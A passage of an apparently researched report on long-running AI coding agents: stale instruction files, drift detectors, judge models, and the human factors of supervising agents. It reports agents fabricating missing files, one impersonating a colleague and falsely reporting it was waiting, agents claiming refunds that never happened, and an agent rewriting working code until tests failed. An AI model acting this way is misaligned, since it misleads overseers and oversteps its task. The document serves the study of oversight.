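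Much of a typical file also repeats what an agent can find by reading the code. The value of information an agent can't find is much clearer. Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, asked models to update code for four invented software libraries, each with 12 requirements. In 154 attempts without the rules or the source files, no model met any requirement. With both in the prompt, 299 of 300 attempts met at least nine of the 12. The comparison is extreme because a working agent can normally open the project's files, but it shows that supplying missing information can determine whether an agent succeeds.

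The null results therefore support shortening instruction files rather than abandoning them. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend including only what agents need and can't find elsewhere, such as unusual conventions. That clearly includes the ban on touching the billing tables, but usually not a list of the project's folders.

### How files go out of date

In *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, Treude and Baltes (2026) used an existing documentation checker to look for outdated references in instruction files. The checker searched the code for each name a file mentioned, such as a function or script. It counted a name as stale if the name was in the code when the file first appeared but is missing from the current version.

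The checker flagged at least one name as out of date in 23.0% of 356 projects, but it flagged only 1.27% of all names. The projects averaged about 50 names each, so even a low rate per name left many projects with at least one flagged name. One researcher inspected 50 flagged names and found that 64% were truly out of date. The checker also misses names that developers added after the file's first version. The researchers treat the 23.0% as a sign that such checks are feasible, not as a precise estimate.

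Ghimire and Damian checked 41,090 references to files and folders in 3,346 projects. They estimate that 2.2% were wrong, compared with 3.5% in the same projects' README files, which are written for people. Slightly more than half of the wrong references had been wrong from the start, including some to folders that the team had planned but never created.

They also followed 44,732 correct references for a median of 1.7 months each. Of these, 2.6% went stale, a median of 20 days after someone wrote the line. Developers or their agents fixed 61% of the stale references, most of them in the same commit that moved the code. References that weren't fixed in that commit tended to stay wrong, and 39% of all stale references were still wrong at the end of the study, a median of 59 days after the path had disappeared.

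Rules matched the code less often than references did. Ghimire and Damian found 184 rules that software could check about which parts of a program may use which others. At least 33 (18%) were already broken when they were written, and nearly all of the broken rules stayed broken. In 26 of the 33 cases, all of the code that broke the rule was older than the project's first instruction file. Many of these rules seem to describe what the team wanted the code to become. For example, one project banned a library that it was "actively removing" while 132 uses of it remained.

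These measurements cover only statements that software can compare with the code. No program can tell from a codebase whether the billing ban is still in force. An instruction file is worth having because some of its lines appear nowhere else, and often only a person can verify those lines.

Automated reminders can help with this. *Codified Context* (2026) describes a project in which outdated documents at least twice led agents to write code that conflicted with recent changes. When a session starts, a script looks up which document covers each recently changed source file and warns the agent if that document has not changed too. The document may still be correct, so somebody should check it.

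### When the file and the code disagree

A stale line can do harm because agents usually trust it over the code. Mohammadi and colleagues gave agents a written standard that contradicted working code. The agents followed the standard in all 39 trials, even when that meant writing worse code. The researchers conclude that an out-of-date file of conventions does more harm than having no file.

Xu and Wu tested this on a larger scale. They built 40 small Python projects in which the code consistently used one set of conventions and the instruction file specified another. In one project, for example, the code recorded messages with Python's logging system, but the file specified plain print statements. Each convention appeared in the code of some projects and in the instruction file of others, so an agent's own preferences could not explain the result. Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 5.5)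 and Codex (running GPT-6 Sol) then added a feature to each project without supervision.

The agents followed the stale file in 90.1% of their choices and the code in 4.2%. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in its final reply in 79 of 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. Codex mentioned it in only two of its 80 runs. In 20 runs, Codex rewrote existing code to match the file, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those.

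Xu and Wu attribute this to how the two sources reach the model. The harness presents the instruction file as instructions and the code as output from a file-reading tool. Developers train models to rank instructions above tool output so that a malicious web page can't take control of an agent. The same training gives an outdated instruction priority over current code.

Their remedy is one sentence in the user's personal instruction file, which applies to all of that user's projects. The sentence tells the agent to follow the existing code when the code and the documentation disagree, and to report each conflict in its final reply. With this sentence in place, agents followed the code in 91.4% of choices and reported conflicts in all 160 runs. No agent rewrote existing code, and the share of runs that passed their tests rose from 89.4% to 100%.

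This is a large effect for very little work, but in all 40 projects tested, the file was wrong and the code was right. In Ghimire and Damian's study, the broken rules are often correct, and the code that breaks them is old code the team wants to move away from. An agent given Xu and Wu's sentence might see 132 uses of the banned library and add another. Nobody has tested the sentence on such projects, and a team in the middle of a migration probably has many such rules.

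The instruction to report conflicts is useful whichever source is wrong. On a long run, it would be better for the agent to report a conflict when it finds one than in its final reply, which may arrive days too late. As Ghimire and Damian recommend, teams can also mark which lines describe the current code and which describe a goal, so that the agent has less to guess.

### An example: the renamed table

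Suppose the engineer in the database migration moves the billing rule from the chat to the instruction file on the first morning. In the new line, the engineer lists the billing tables ("invoices", "payments" and "accounts_v2") and forbids agents to change them. On day two, a colleague on the billing team renames "accounts_v2" to "customer_accounts" but doesn't update the file.

A new session starts on day three, and the harness loads the full rule. The agent needs to restructure some customer records, which it finds in "customer_accounts". That table isn't on the list, so the agent changes it. The tests pass because none of them covers billing.

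No text was lost here, and the agent followed the list as written. Xu and Wu's sentence would not have prevented the damage either, because the database shows the table's new name but not whether agents may change the table.

Several people had a chance to catch the error:

| Point in the run | Who could catch it | What they could do | What could go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Day one, writing the rule | The engineer | Explain that the rule covers every table the billing team owns, whatever its name | The agent may not know which tables those are |
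| Day two, renaming the table | The colleague, or whoever reviews the change | Search for the old name and correct the file in the same commit | Neither may know that the file exists |
| Day two, automated checks | Whoever maintains the checks | Flag names in the file that have vanished from the code | An old script may still contain the name, so the check finds it |
| Day three, starting the session | The engineer | Have the agent confirm that every listed table exists | The agent may guess instead of reporting a missing table |
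| Day three, during the run | The colleague on call | Respond to an alert about changes to billing tables | The alert may use the same outdated list |
| After the run | The reviewer | Compare the changed tables with the billing team's current list | The damage has already happened |

When Mohammadi and colleagues withheld a fact that agents needed, some models reported in every trial that they were stuck. Others never did, and instead made up the missing file or value and continued.

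The rename is the best moment to catch the problem, because nothing has gone wrong yet and the correction takes one line. Most real corrections also happen then. But the colleague may not know the rule, and the engineer, who does, may not hear about the new name. Someone has to tell the billing team that the file depends on their table names, or arrange for the engineer to review changes to those names, because asking both people to be careful won't fix this.

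If the company also restricts the agents' database account, as suggested earlier, it should list the tables agents may change rather than those they may not. Then, if someone renames a protected table and forgets to update the list, agents still can't change it.

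## Tests of methods for detecting drift

Software can look for drift by comparing a run with a reference, such as the original instructions, the plan or the current state of the files. This works only if some sign of the error appears before the run fails. A November 2026 study suggests that most failed runs contain such a sign, but that agents rarely act on it.

### Evidence that agents ignored

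Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, took 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems from two public collections. They had a language model read each run in full, trace the failure to its earliest cause, and look for evidence that contradicted the error and appeared before the run failed. The model found such evidence in 68 runs (72%). In 60 of those (88%), no agent acted on it. In 41 of these 60 runs, the agents never mentioned the evidence, and in the other 19 they acknowledged it but carried on. One checking agent noted that its distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

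An agent or tool flagged a deviation in 29 of the 95 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Agents usually responded with a new plan that changed their next action but kept the same mistaken belief, so they got stuck again in a slightly different way.

The researchers also describe an extreme case from another collection. An agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

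For each failed run, the annotating model also judged which kinds of check could have reached the error:

| Check | What it examines | Failed runs it could have reached |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent judge | Evidence that the working agents did not use | 74% |
| Task contract | Whether the work still fits a goal and limits that someone fixed at the start | 67% |
| Rechecking state | Whether the agent's beliefs match the actual files, pages or records | 43% |
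| Stall rule | Whether the run is going in circles | 40% |
| Source tracking | Whether each stored fact came from somewhere | 38% |
| Human review | Whatever the reviewer chooses to read | 33% |

Nobody reran the agents with these checks in place, so the percentages are informed guesses. The researchers had no second annotator to compare with, although they placed the cause within one step of the human label in 59% of the runs that had one. Many of the runs were also short, since 59 of the 95 came from a group with a median of nine steps.

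A bigger limitation is that the study covered only failed runs. Agents may ignore contradictory evidence just as often in successful runs. If they do, a check that reacts to every contradiction would raise many false alarms. Tests of actual detectors are therefore more informative.

### Comparing a summary with the history it replaces

In ordinary compaction, every step after the summary depends on it, so nothing independent is left to compare it with. Slipstream, a system from May 2026, gets around this by letting the agent work on from the full text for a little longer:

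1. When the text reaches a set length, a model starts writing the summary while the agent continues from the original text.
2. The agent completes a few more steps in the meantime, on average 2.1 in web research and 3.7 in coding.
3. A judging model compares the summary with those steps. It checks that the summary supports the same plan and contains the facts and constraints that the steps relied on.
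4. If the summary scores at least seven out of ten, the harness adopts it. Otherwise the harness first repairs whatever the judge found missing or wrong.

*Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with ordinary compaction, using two open-weight models. Success rates rose by 2.6 to 8.8 percentage points in coding and by 1.3 to 4.6 points in web research. Runs also finished 11 to 40% sooner, because the agent no longer waited for the summary. When the researchers still ran the summariser alongside the agent but accepted every summary without judging it, success rates barely improved, so the gain in success came from the judging. The judge took less than 1% of the running time, but the method needs spare computing capacity to run the summariser and the agent at the same time.

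The coding tests triggered compaction at only 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, far below the limits of commercial agents. About 12% of the summary errors in coding first affected the agent's behaviour after the checking window had closed, so the judge could not catch them.

The short window is a bigger problem for rules. In the database migration, an agent might have no reason to think about the billing tables until the next day, so a summary that omitted the ban would match the agent's next four steps perfectly. The method also compares the summary with the agent's own behaviour, so if the agent had drifted before the compaction, a summary that accurately reflected the drift would pass.

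Source-Judged Compaction, from October 2026, checks for content that a summary has added. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (Min and Chen, 2026) found that up to 67.7% of the "to do" items in summaries from OpenClaw, a widely used agent system, had no source in what the agent's tools had returned. In 29 of 35 failed runs, the agent caused the failure by carrying out a specific entry in the summary. For example, a user asked for a copy of yesterday's habit log "except I did not meditate today". The summary turned this into an instruction to leave meditation out, so the agent deleted the line instead of changing the answer to "no".

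Their method splits each summary into entries and retrieves the tool outputs that seem relevant to each entry. A judging model then estimates the probability that the entry came from those outputs or from the previous summary, and the software deletes entries with a probability below 0.5. In the habit-log task, the method deleted the invented instruction, and the agent succeeded in all three attempts.

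Min and Chen tested this on two sets of simulated office and app tasks with two models. The share of tasks that agents solved in all three attempts rose by 2.1 to 8.9 percentage points. Average success rose in three of the four settings and fell by one point in the other. The judge cost less than $2 per 1,000 tasks, and the shorter summaries slightly reduced the agents' own token use. But when the model that wrote the summaries also judged them, results were worse in three of the four settings than with no pruning.

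In a labelled sample, entries supported by a source were only slightly more likely to be correct than unsupported ones (92.2% versus 90.6%). The method only deletes entries, so it cannot restore a missing rule.

The software might even remove a rule that survived, because the judge does not count user messages as a source. In these tests, the user's single instruction stayed visible throughout, so an agent could sometimes, but not always, recover a deleted restriction from it. In one task, the software deleted a note limiting who should receive a text message. One model recovered the limit from the instruction, but the other did not and failed in two of three attempts. If the engineer in the migration had used a later chat message to ban changes to the billing tables, the software could delete the ban for lack of a source. Min and Chen acknowledge that conversations with several user messages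 would need different treatment, which they have not tested.

Both methods therefore make summaries more useful as working notes, but neither does much to protect a rule that the agent does not need yet. Keeping such rules outside the summary is still safer.

### Rechecking the files or database

Another approach checks what the agent changed rather than what it reports. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) sets out the basic procedure. For each action, a developer defines what should be true afterwards. The software then reads the file or database without changing it and returns "true", "false" or "unknown". The paper explains that "unknown" is necessary because some systems take time to show a change. A check that is too strict makes the agent repeat an action that worked, while one that is too loose accepts half-finished work.

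Checking before an action can prevent damage. *StateWise* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent whose memory lists a branch of the code as unprotected when it is now protected. Unless that memory is corrected, the agent overwrites the branch. The form of an action also affects whether an error is noticed. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) notes that an instruction to insert text after line 12 will go through even if the lines have moved, whereas an edit that quotes the surrounding text will fail visibly.

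StateAct, a system for agents that operate desktop software, has a fresh model check the final result. This model receives the original task and read access to the machine, but not the agent's messages or plan. In one run it found that only 8 of 14 events had reached the calendar, although a complete copy was in the downloads folder. But Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026) report in *StateAct* that the check passed 68 of the 76 imperfect results that reached it. It was good at finding missing or unsaved work. Most of the errors it missed were wrong values, which it could have caught only by redoing the reasoning correctly.

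Ordinary code does better than a model when people can define the defect precisely. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026) describes a test with 24 evidence files about computer networks, each containing one visible defect, such as an outdated snapshot. Two small language models accepted all 24 files, while a rule-based checker rejected them all. The researchers had written the checker for exactly those defects, so its perfect score doesn't show whether it would catch unexpected ones. The billing ban is a good candidate for such a check, since a short script can compare the billing tables with a copy from the first morning.

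### Asking another model to judge the work

A judging model can look for problems that nobody defined in advance. The harness gives it the original goal and rules, lets it inspect the current work, and prompts it to report anything in the work that doesn't match them. The report goes to the agent or a person.

The judge adds little if it only sees what the worker saw. If compaction has removed the ban on changing the billing tables and the judge reads the same summary, even a capable judge has no basis for flagging changes to them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) therefore advises reviewers to start from the acceptance criteria and the work itself, not the author's explanation. According to *VeriHarness* (2026), the judge can even be the same model as the worker if it has different information or a narrower question to answer.

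*VADE* (2026) shows that an inspector who sees an existing analysis can miss many defects. Normally, a second worker derived each answer from the evidence without seeing the first analysis. For the test, the researchers replaced this worker with an inspector who received both the evidence and the analysis. The inspector missed 16 of 28 defects in which the evidence also supported another reasonable answer. The test used only defects that the second worker had already found, so it could not show whether the inspector would find defects that the second worker had missed.

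*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison, reports more encouraging results. It tested 17 ways of checking coding agents, using seven models as the agents. A separate critic that could run its own checks on the live files raised average success by 5.9 to 9.5 percentage points on command-line tasks and 3.9 to 6.6 points on software repairs. It added at most 25% to the cost. Standing instructions telling the agent to check its own work raised success by only 3 to 4 points. Refusing the agent's first attempt to finish sometimes worked nearly as well as a critic, but cost 48 to 76% more.

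The same experiment gives mixed support to the advice to ignore the agent's account. The critic helped more on command-line tasks when it also saw the record of the agent's steps, but it did better on visual tasks without that record. Seeing the actual work seems to matter more than strictly avoiding the agent's explanations.

Judges that read only the record of a run do much worse. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied customer-service agents that announced a success the database did not support, such as a refund of $686 that never happened. Five judging models could barely distinguish these runs from real successes. The best scored 0.64 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. Giving the judges the full task specification didn't help. They tended to treat confident language as evidence that the agent had finished. A simple classifier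 based on word patterns scored 0.83, although it did less well when moved from airline to retail conversations.

Even when a judge recognises that a run failed, it often can't find where the run went wrong. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, had people mark the first mistake in real agent runs and asked six leading models to find it. The best model found the exact step in 26.8% of failed software runs and 32.3% of failed computer-use runs. Newer models may do better. A small model that the researchers trained on these labels located mistakes more accurately than much larger ones.

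### Comparing milestones with the plan

A written plan gives the software a more detailed reference than the goal alone. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) has a judging model compare the two in this way:

1. List the steps in the declared plan that the agent should carry out.
2. Look in the run for an action or result that shows each step happened. The agent's own statement that it did the step is not enough.
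3. Mark each step as complete, partly complete or missing. Ignore retries and extra actions unless they replaced a planned step.
4. If the agent explicitly revised the plan, judge the remaining work against the new version.

The last rule prevents false alarms when an agent finds a better method, but it can also let drift go undetected. For example, the migration agent could add the billing tables to its plan and then follow that plan perfectly. The limits on the work therefore belong in a separate document that the agent cannot edit.

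Arjmandi's puzzle-playing system has a stricter standard of evidence. The agent must record a prediction before it acts, and ordinary code accepts a belief only if the outcome matches the prediction. This method suits a game with clear rules better than most office work.

Some monitors intervene during the run. LivePlan, the system in *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026), sends corrections when a coding agent departs from its plan. It allows at most five blocking interventions in a row, so it can't stall the run forever. An agent that has ignored five corrections probably needs a person's attention.

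### How many alerts are real

Suppose a company has 1,000 agent runs, of which 2% drift. Its detector catches 90% of the runs that drift and wrongly flags 5% of those that don't.

- Of the 20 runs that drift, it flags 18 and misses 2.
- Of the 980 sound runs, it wrongly flags 49.
- It raises 67 alerts in total, of which 18 (27%) are real.

The detector correctly classifies 95% of the sound runs, but almost three-quarters of its alerts are false because sound runs outnumber drifting ones by 49 to 1.

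Real detectors can be much worse. The figures that Rahman and colleagues report for software runs imply that GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged about 55% of the correct runs and Claude Opus 4.6 about 17%. If they performed the same way on the company's 1,000 runs, the results would be:

| Detector | Real alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real | Drifting runs missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
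| Invented detector | 18 | 49 | 27% | 2 |
| Same detector, wrongly flagging only 1% | 18 | 10 | 65% | 2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16 | 537 | 3% | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | 167 | 4% | 14 |

This comparison is rough because the benchmark covers all kinds of failure, not just drift. Also, about half of its software runs had failed, which made the judges' alerts look far more reliable than they would be where failures are rare.

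*AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2026) has an auditing model decide at every step whether to continue or raise an alarm. This could stop an error before it spreads, but each check can also raise a false alarm, so false alarms are harder to control in long runs. With hourly checks over three days and a 5% false-alarm rate per check, about 97% of sound runs would trigger at least one false alarm if the errors were independent. Keeping the chance of any false alarm during a sound run to 5% would require a rate of about 0.07% per check.

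A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but can stop the detector from raising any alerts. When *PrefixGuard* (2026) set thresholds to allow about 10% false alarms, 25 of 48 detector runs never raised an alert. A team whose detector raises no alerts should therefore test it on runs known to contain drift.

A second check can help if it makes different mistakes. Suppose the company passes its 67 alerts to another detector with the same accuracy. If the two detectors' mistakes are independent, about 19 alerts remain, 16 of them real, but the number of missed runs rises from 2 to 4. If both detectors read the same faulty summary, the second will probably repeat many of the first one's mistakes.

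A person then has to review each remaining alert to find out which instructions were in force, what the agent did, and whether anyone had agreed to a change. At 20 minutes each, 67 alerts take about 22 hours to review, including 16 hours on false alarms. An alert may also point to the wrong place. On software runs, GPT-5.5 located the first mistake to within three steps only about half the time.

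This work is also hard to assign because it can require specialist knowledge. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, give the example of a bank whose software flags an agent's decision about a new client. The reviewer has to judge whether the decision was defensible or discriminatory, which requires knowledge of banking as well as skill at sorting alerts. They recommend monitoring high-stakes work more heavily instead of treating every agent alike.

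### What remains for people

People still have to set the reference that a detector checks against. Slipstream compares a summary with the agent's next steps, and Source-Judged Compaction compares a summary with tool outputs. A plan monitor uses a plan that the agent may have written. Any of these references may differ from what the user wants. In the migration, the engineer has to state which tables are off limits and update the detector when that changes.

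The detector also needs regular checks, because a supplier can change the judging model without notice. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes regularly having the judge rescore a fixed set of examples that people have labelled. If its scores on those examples shift, the judge has changed, whether or not the agents have drifted.

People also have to decide whether a deviation is legitimate. A script can report within seconds that an agent has altered a billing table, but it can't check whether the billing team approved the change in a meeting that morning. Whoever answers the alert needs to know this or be able to reach someone who does.

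Correcting an error often takes more than restoring the agent's earlier state. Wang, Wen and colleagues judged that this would have been enough in only 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the restored agent would have repeated the error. The person who answers the alert therefore needs the authority to stop the run and change its instructions, and enough time to check the agent's work so far.

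## Theory: why people who supervise reliable systems miss failures

Deciding what to do about an alert takes skill, attention and an up-to-date picture of the work. Psychologists who studied power plants and aircraft argued decades ago that automation weakens all three, and that better automation can make the problem worse.

### The ironies of automation

The classic version of the argument comes from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). It concerns industrial plants where a computer runs the process and a human operator stands by. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator with whatever they can't. The argument has five premises:

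1. Automation takes over the routine work. The operator still has to watch for failures and take over when one occurs.
2. Skills fade without practice, and people struggle to recall knowledge that they rarely use.
3. Operators who aren't running the process lack a current picture of it. In manually run plants, some arrived 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to build one.
4. Nobody can watch closely for long when almost nothing happens. Bainbridge put the limit at about half an hour, even for highly motivated people.
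5. Operators usually have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal running.

These premises imply that operators are least prepared when they are most needed. A more reliable system gives them even less practice, so Bainbridge suggested that operators of the most successful systems may need the most training.

If a company uses a computer because it makes better decisions than people, even a well-practiced operator can't check those decisions by making them again, and can only judge whether they look acceptable. That judgment still takes expertise, because, as *The ironies of human factors* (2025) explains, unskilled monitors wouldn't know what to look for. Making operators record readings doesn't guarantee attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are, and clicking "approve" probably takes even less thought.

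The argument applies only partly to AI agents. A pilot may have seconds to respond, but an engineer can usually pause a database migration and spend an hour reading. Bainbridge thought people could be impressive problem solvers when they weren't under time pressure. Slow reactions therefore matter less here than fading knowledge and unnoticed failures.

Bainbridge also warned that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is out of control. Agents can hide problems too. Some models that Mohammadi and colleagues tested made up a missing file and carried on.

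### Attention and situation awareness

Researchers had usually studied automation complacency and automation bias separately. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and proposed a single explanation based on attention. They found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. An engineer who answers email and reviews two other projects during the migration is therefore at risk, even if they are conscientious. Reducing their other work should help more than reminding them to be careful.

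What people attend to also affects what they understand. A National Academies text quotes Mica Endsley's definition of situation awareness: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. In the migration, this means seeing that an agent has opened "customer_accounts", recognising it as a renamed billing table, and realising that the next step will change it.

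A National Academies presentation connects these levels to different failures. People who stop looking at the process don't notice when it fails. People who notice but don't understand what the automation is doing may intervene incorrectly, too late or not at all. An alert can draw the engineer's attention to "customer_accounts", but it won't help much if they don't know what the table is.

Giving people some of the work back may help with both problems. According to *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, returning control to the operator from time to time can prevent complacency. For example, the engineer could convert one table by hand each day, which would also keep their skills in use and show them the current state of the database.

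### Four conditions for effective oversight

According to Passi and Singh, a person overseeing an agent needs knowledge, observation, control and timely intervention. The colleague on call during the migration could lack the necessary knowledge if they know the agent software well but have never heard of the billing rule.

| Condition | What it requires | What the colleague has |
| --- | --- | --- |
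| Knowledge | Understanding what the agent can do, how it fails and how to control it | Experience with the agent, but no knowledge of the billing rule |
| Observation | Seeing and interpreting the agent's steps as well as its output | A scrolling log with thousands of lines |
| Control | Limiting the agent's tools, data and actions | No authority to change database permissions |
| Timely intervention | Pausing, redirecting or reversing the work before errors compound | A stop button that works at any time |

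The colleague can stop the agent but has no way of knowing when. Passi and Singh argue that intervention depends on the other three conditions. Builders still tend to emphasise intervention, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent did.

Even if the colleague learns the rule, they cannot block the billing tables alone, so they can act on a suspicion only by stopping the whole migration. If a false alarm would waste a night's work, they may wait for more evidence while the agent continues.

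The framework helps identify what is missing, but it doesn't specify how much knowledge or observation is enough. Passi and Singh also define knowledge mainly in terms of the agent system, whereas the colleague lacks a fact about the task. A company could train everyone thoroughly on its agent software and still have this problem.

### Blame without enough control

If the agent damages the billing tables overnight, the company may blame the colleague because they were on duty. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people can take the blame for failures of automated systems they had limited control over. The term compares the nearest human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

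At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators relied on another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had also ignored recurring problems with the filter that clogged and started the accident. Early headlines nevertheless focused on human error.

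Elish finds a similar pattern in the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot returned control to the pilots, and one of them wrongly raised the nose. The wings then met the oncoming air at such a steep angle that the computer treated the readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back. Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but this plane still had the old ones.

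The concept identifies situations where operators' share of the blame exceeds their share of control, but it doesn't clear them of all responsibility. The operators in both cases made mistakes, and Elish thinks the Air France pilots had enough information and time to recover.

Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. When software errors in the Therac-25 radiation machine caused massive overdoses, the press blamed the computer. The technicians could have learned of the malfunction only from patients who reported pain, and investigators had found the manufacturer at fault before the accidents became public. Elish suggests that moral crumple zones are more likely to form right after a highly publicised accident. Her handful of famous cases can't show how common these zones are, and she examines public perceptions of blame rather than legal liability.

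Approval records could make the problem worse for people who supervise agents. A log may show that the colleague approved a change at 3 a.m., but not that the request used an unfamiliar table name and that nobody had told them the rule. A company that wants to assign blame fairly needs to record what the approver could see and do.

### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Bainbridge's operators lose skills because the machine does the work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing agents also weakens the abilities that oversight requires. People who hand over difficult work get less practice at weighing evidence, and beginners may never learn the work well enough to judge it. Reviewers start to rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan or that code is correct because it passes its tests.

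They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, tired reviewers will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim. The next version then produces more of these, which makes careless approval even easier. This is a reasonable concern, but they don't measure the effect in a deployed agent.

Much of their evidence comes from people using AI rather than supervising it. For instance, they cite initial evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model. This doesn't show that someone who reviews agents' code all day becomes worse at reviewing it. The argument also treats tiredness and loss of skill together, although breaks and shorter shifts can help a tired reviewer, while one who has lost skills needs to do some of the work without AI.

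Mitchell and colleagues dispute the view that users will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions, and that agents are changing too quickly for adaptation alone to solve the problem. The second argument is more convincing, because people can only learn a tool's weaknesses if these stay the same for a while.

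Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with those who expect better explanations and logs to solve the problem, but they point out that people need attention and skill to use an explanation, and that explanations can increase misplaced trust. Better software also can't fix an exhausting work schedule.

Nobody has demonstrated a third view, that well-aligned agents will make oversight unnecessary. The argument against it is that agents serving people with conflicting needs will still sometimes fail. Training on human preferences may not help if the people giving the feedback have become less critical.

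### When checking less makes sense

None of these replies deals with what may be the strongest objection, which is that checking a reliable agent less can be a sensible use of time. A check is worth doing, on financial grounds alone, when:

chance of an error × chance of catching it × cost of the error > cost of the check

Suppose a check costs $15 of an engineer's time and catches 40% of errors, and an uncaught error costs $500. If the agent makes an error in 10% of its changes, each check prevents $20 in losses on average and is worth doing. If the error rate falls to 1%, each check prevents only $2 in losses on average, and the engineer should usually skip it.

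Checking everything can cancel out the benefit of automation. Bainbridge cites a study in which performance was worse with computer assistance, because the operator made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to the workload.

By the same calculation, checking is still worthwhile where errors are expensive. If a change has only a 0.1% chance of damaging the billing tables but the damage would cost $100,000, a check saves $40 on average. A rational reviewer would move effort towards the dangerous changes rather than reduce it everywhere.

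Reviewers struggle to judge how much to check because they don't know the true error rate. If 1,000 changes contain 50 errors and a reviewer checks every change but catches only 40% of the errors, they find 20 and may conclude that the error rate is 2% instead of 5%. If they then check less, they will find fewer errors and may become even more confident. An update to the model can also change the error rate without warning. And skipping a check can be sensible for the engineer but bad for the company, because the engineer saves time and someone else may have to deal with the damage.

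The objection is therefore correct about many routine checks. Checking less isn't by itself evidence of complacency. It becomes a problem when people check less than the risk justifies, or don't check more when the risk rises. Checks also give the reviewer practice and information about the error rate, which the formula leaves out, so it makes sense to check a small random sample of routine changes even when the formula alone wouldn't justify it.

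A company can estimate how many errors its reviewers catch by planting known ones, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend. Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing a computer's failures to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. A company could reduce this risk by telling reviewers about the practice and planting few errors. If planted errors are common, reviewers may look harder than usual, and the company would overestimate how many errors they normally catch. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data to judge employees' performance.

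### Should a different person check the work?

Mitchell and colleagues recommend separating the person who benefits from an agent's output from the person who approves it. An engineer who has promised to finish the migration on the third day has a reason to overlook a problem that would delay it. The engineer has also spent two days reading the agent's explanations, and people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own view. A new reviewer doesn't have the same deadline and can look at the database before reading the agent's account.

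However, the engineer knows what the work is for and which rules apply. A separate reviewer has to learn this, which may take hours for a three-day run, and can miss a rule that the engineer forgot to mention. Each may also assume that the other is checking. Bainbridge noted that human teams run into trouble when responsibilities are unclear, and that monitoring can be a very boring but very responsible job. Someone who only reviews may also lose the skills that reviewing requires.

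The benefit of a second reviewer depends on whether the two people miss the same errors. Suppose each misses 60%. If their misses are independent, they jointly miss 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%. If they rely on the same cues, such as the agent's summary and a passing test suite, they may miss exactly the same errors, and the joint figure stays at 60%. Out of 100 errors:

| How their misses overlap | Errors that both miss |
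| --- | --- |
| The second reviewer misses everything the first missed | 60 |
| The second reviewer misses 80% of what the first missed | 48 |
| The misses are independent | 36 |
| The reviewers catch entirely different errors | 20 |

Two reviewers can catch more failures together than they would if their misses were independent, provided they look for different problems. One could read the code changes while the other compares the billing tables with a copy from the first morning.

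Two reviewers can also do worse than one. If each relaxes because the other is there, and their individual miss rates rise from 60% to 80%, together they miss 64% of failures even if their misses are independent.

Separating the roles is therefore most justified for the final check before a step that is hard or impossible to undo. During the run, the engineer's knowledge probably matters more than a newcomer's independence. The separate reviewer should get the original instructions, access to the database, and the authority to stop the release. Alternating roles would help both people keep their skills.

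### What experiments can test

Several of these claims make predictions that experiments could contradict:

| Claim | Possible experiment | Result that would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Competing tasks cause complacency | Give some reviewers a second task and compare how many planted errors they catch | The second task makes no difference |
| Returning control prevents complacency | Have some reviewers do part of the work by hand between reviews | They catch no more errors than the others |
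| Oversight degrades skill | Randomly assign people to supervise agents or do the work themselves for several months, then test both groups without AI | Both groups perform equally well |
| Effective intervention needs knowledge, observation and control | Remove one at a time, such as by withholding a rule | People intervene just as well without it |
| Different evidence makes a second reviewer more useful | Give pairs of reviewers either the same or different evidence | Both kinds of pair miss equally many errors |
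| Operators take more blame than their control warrants | Describe the same accident to different readers, but vary how much control the operator had | Blame falls in proportion to control |

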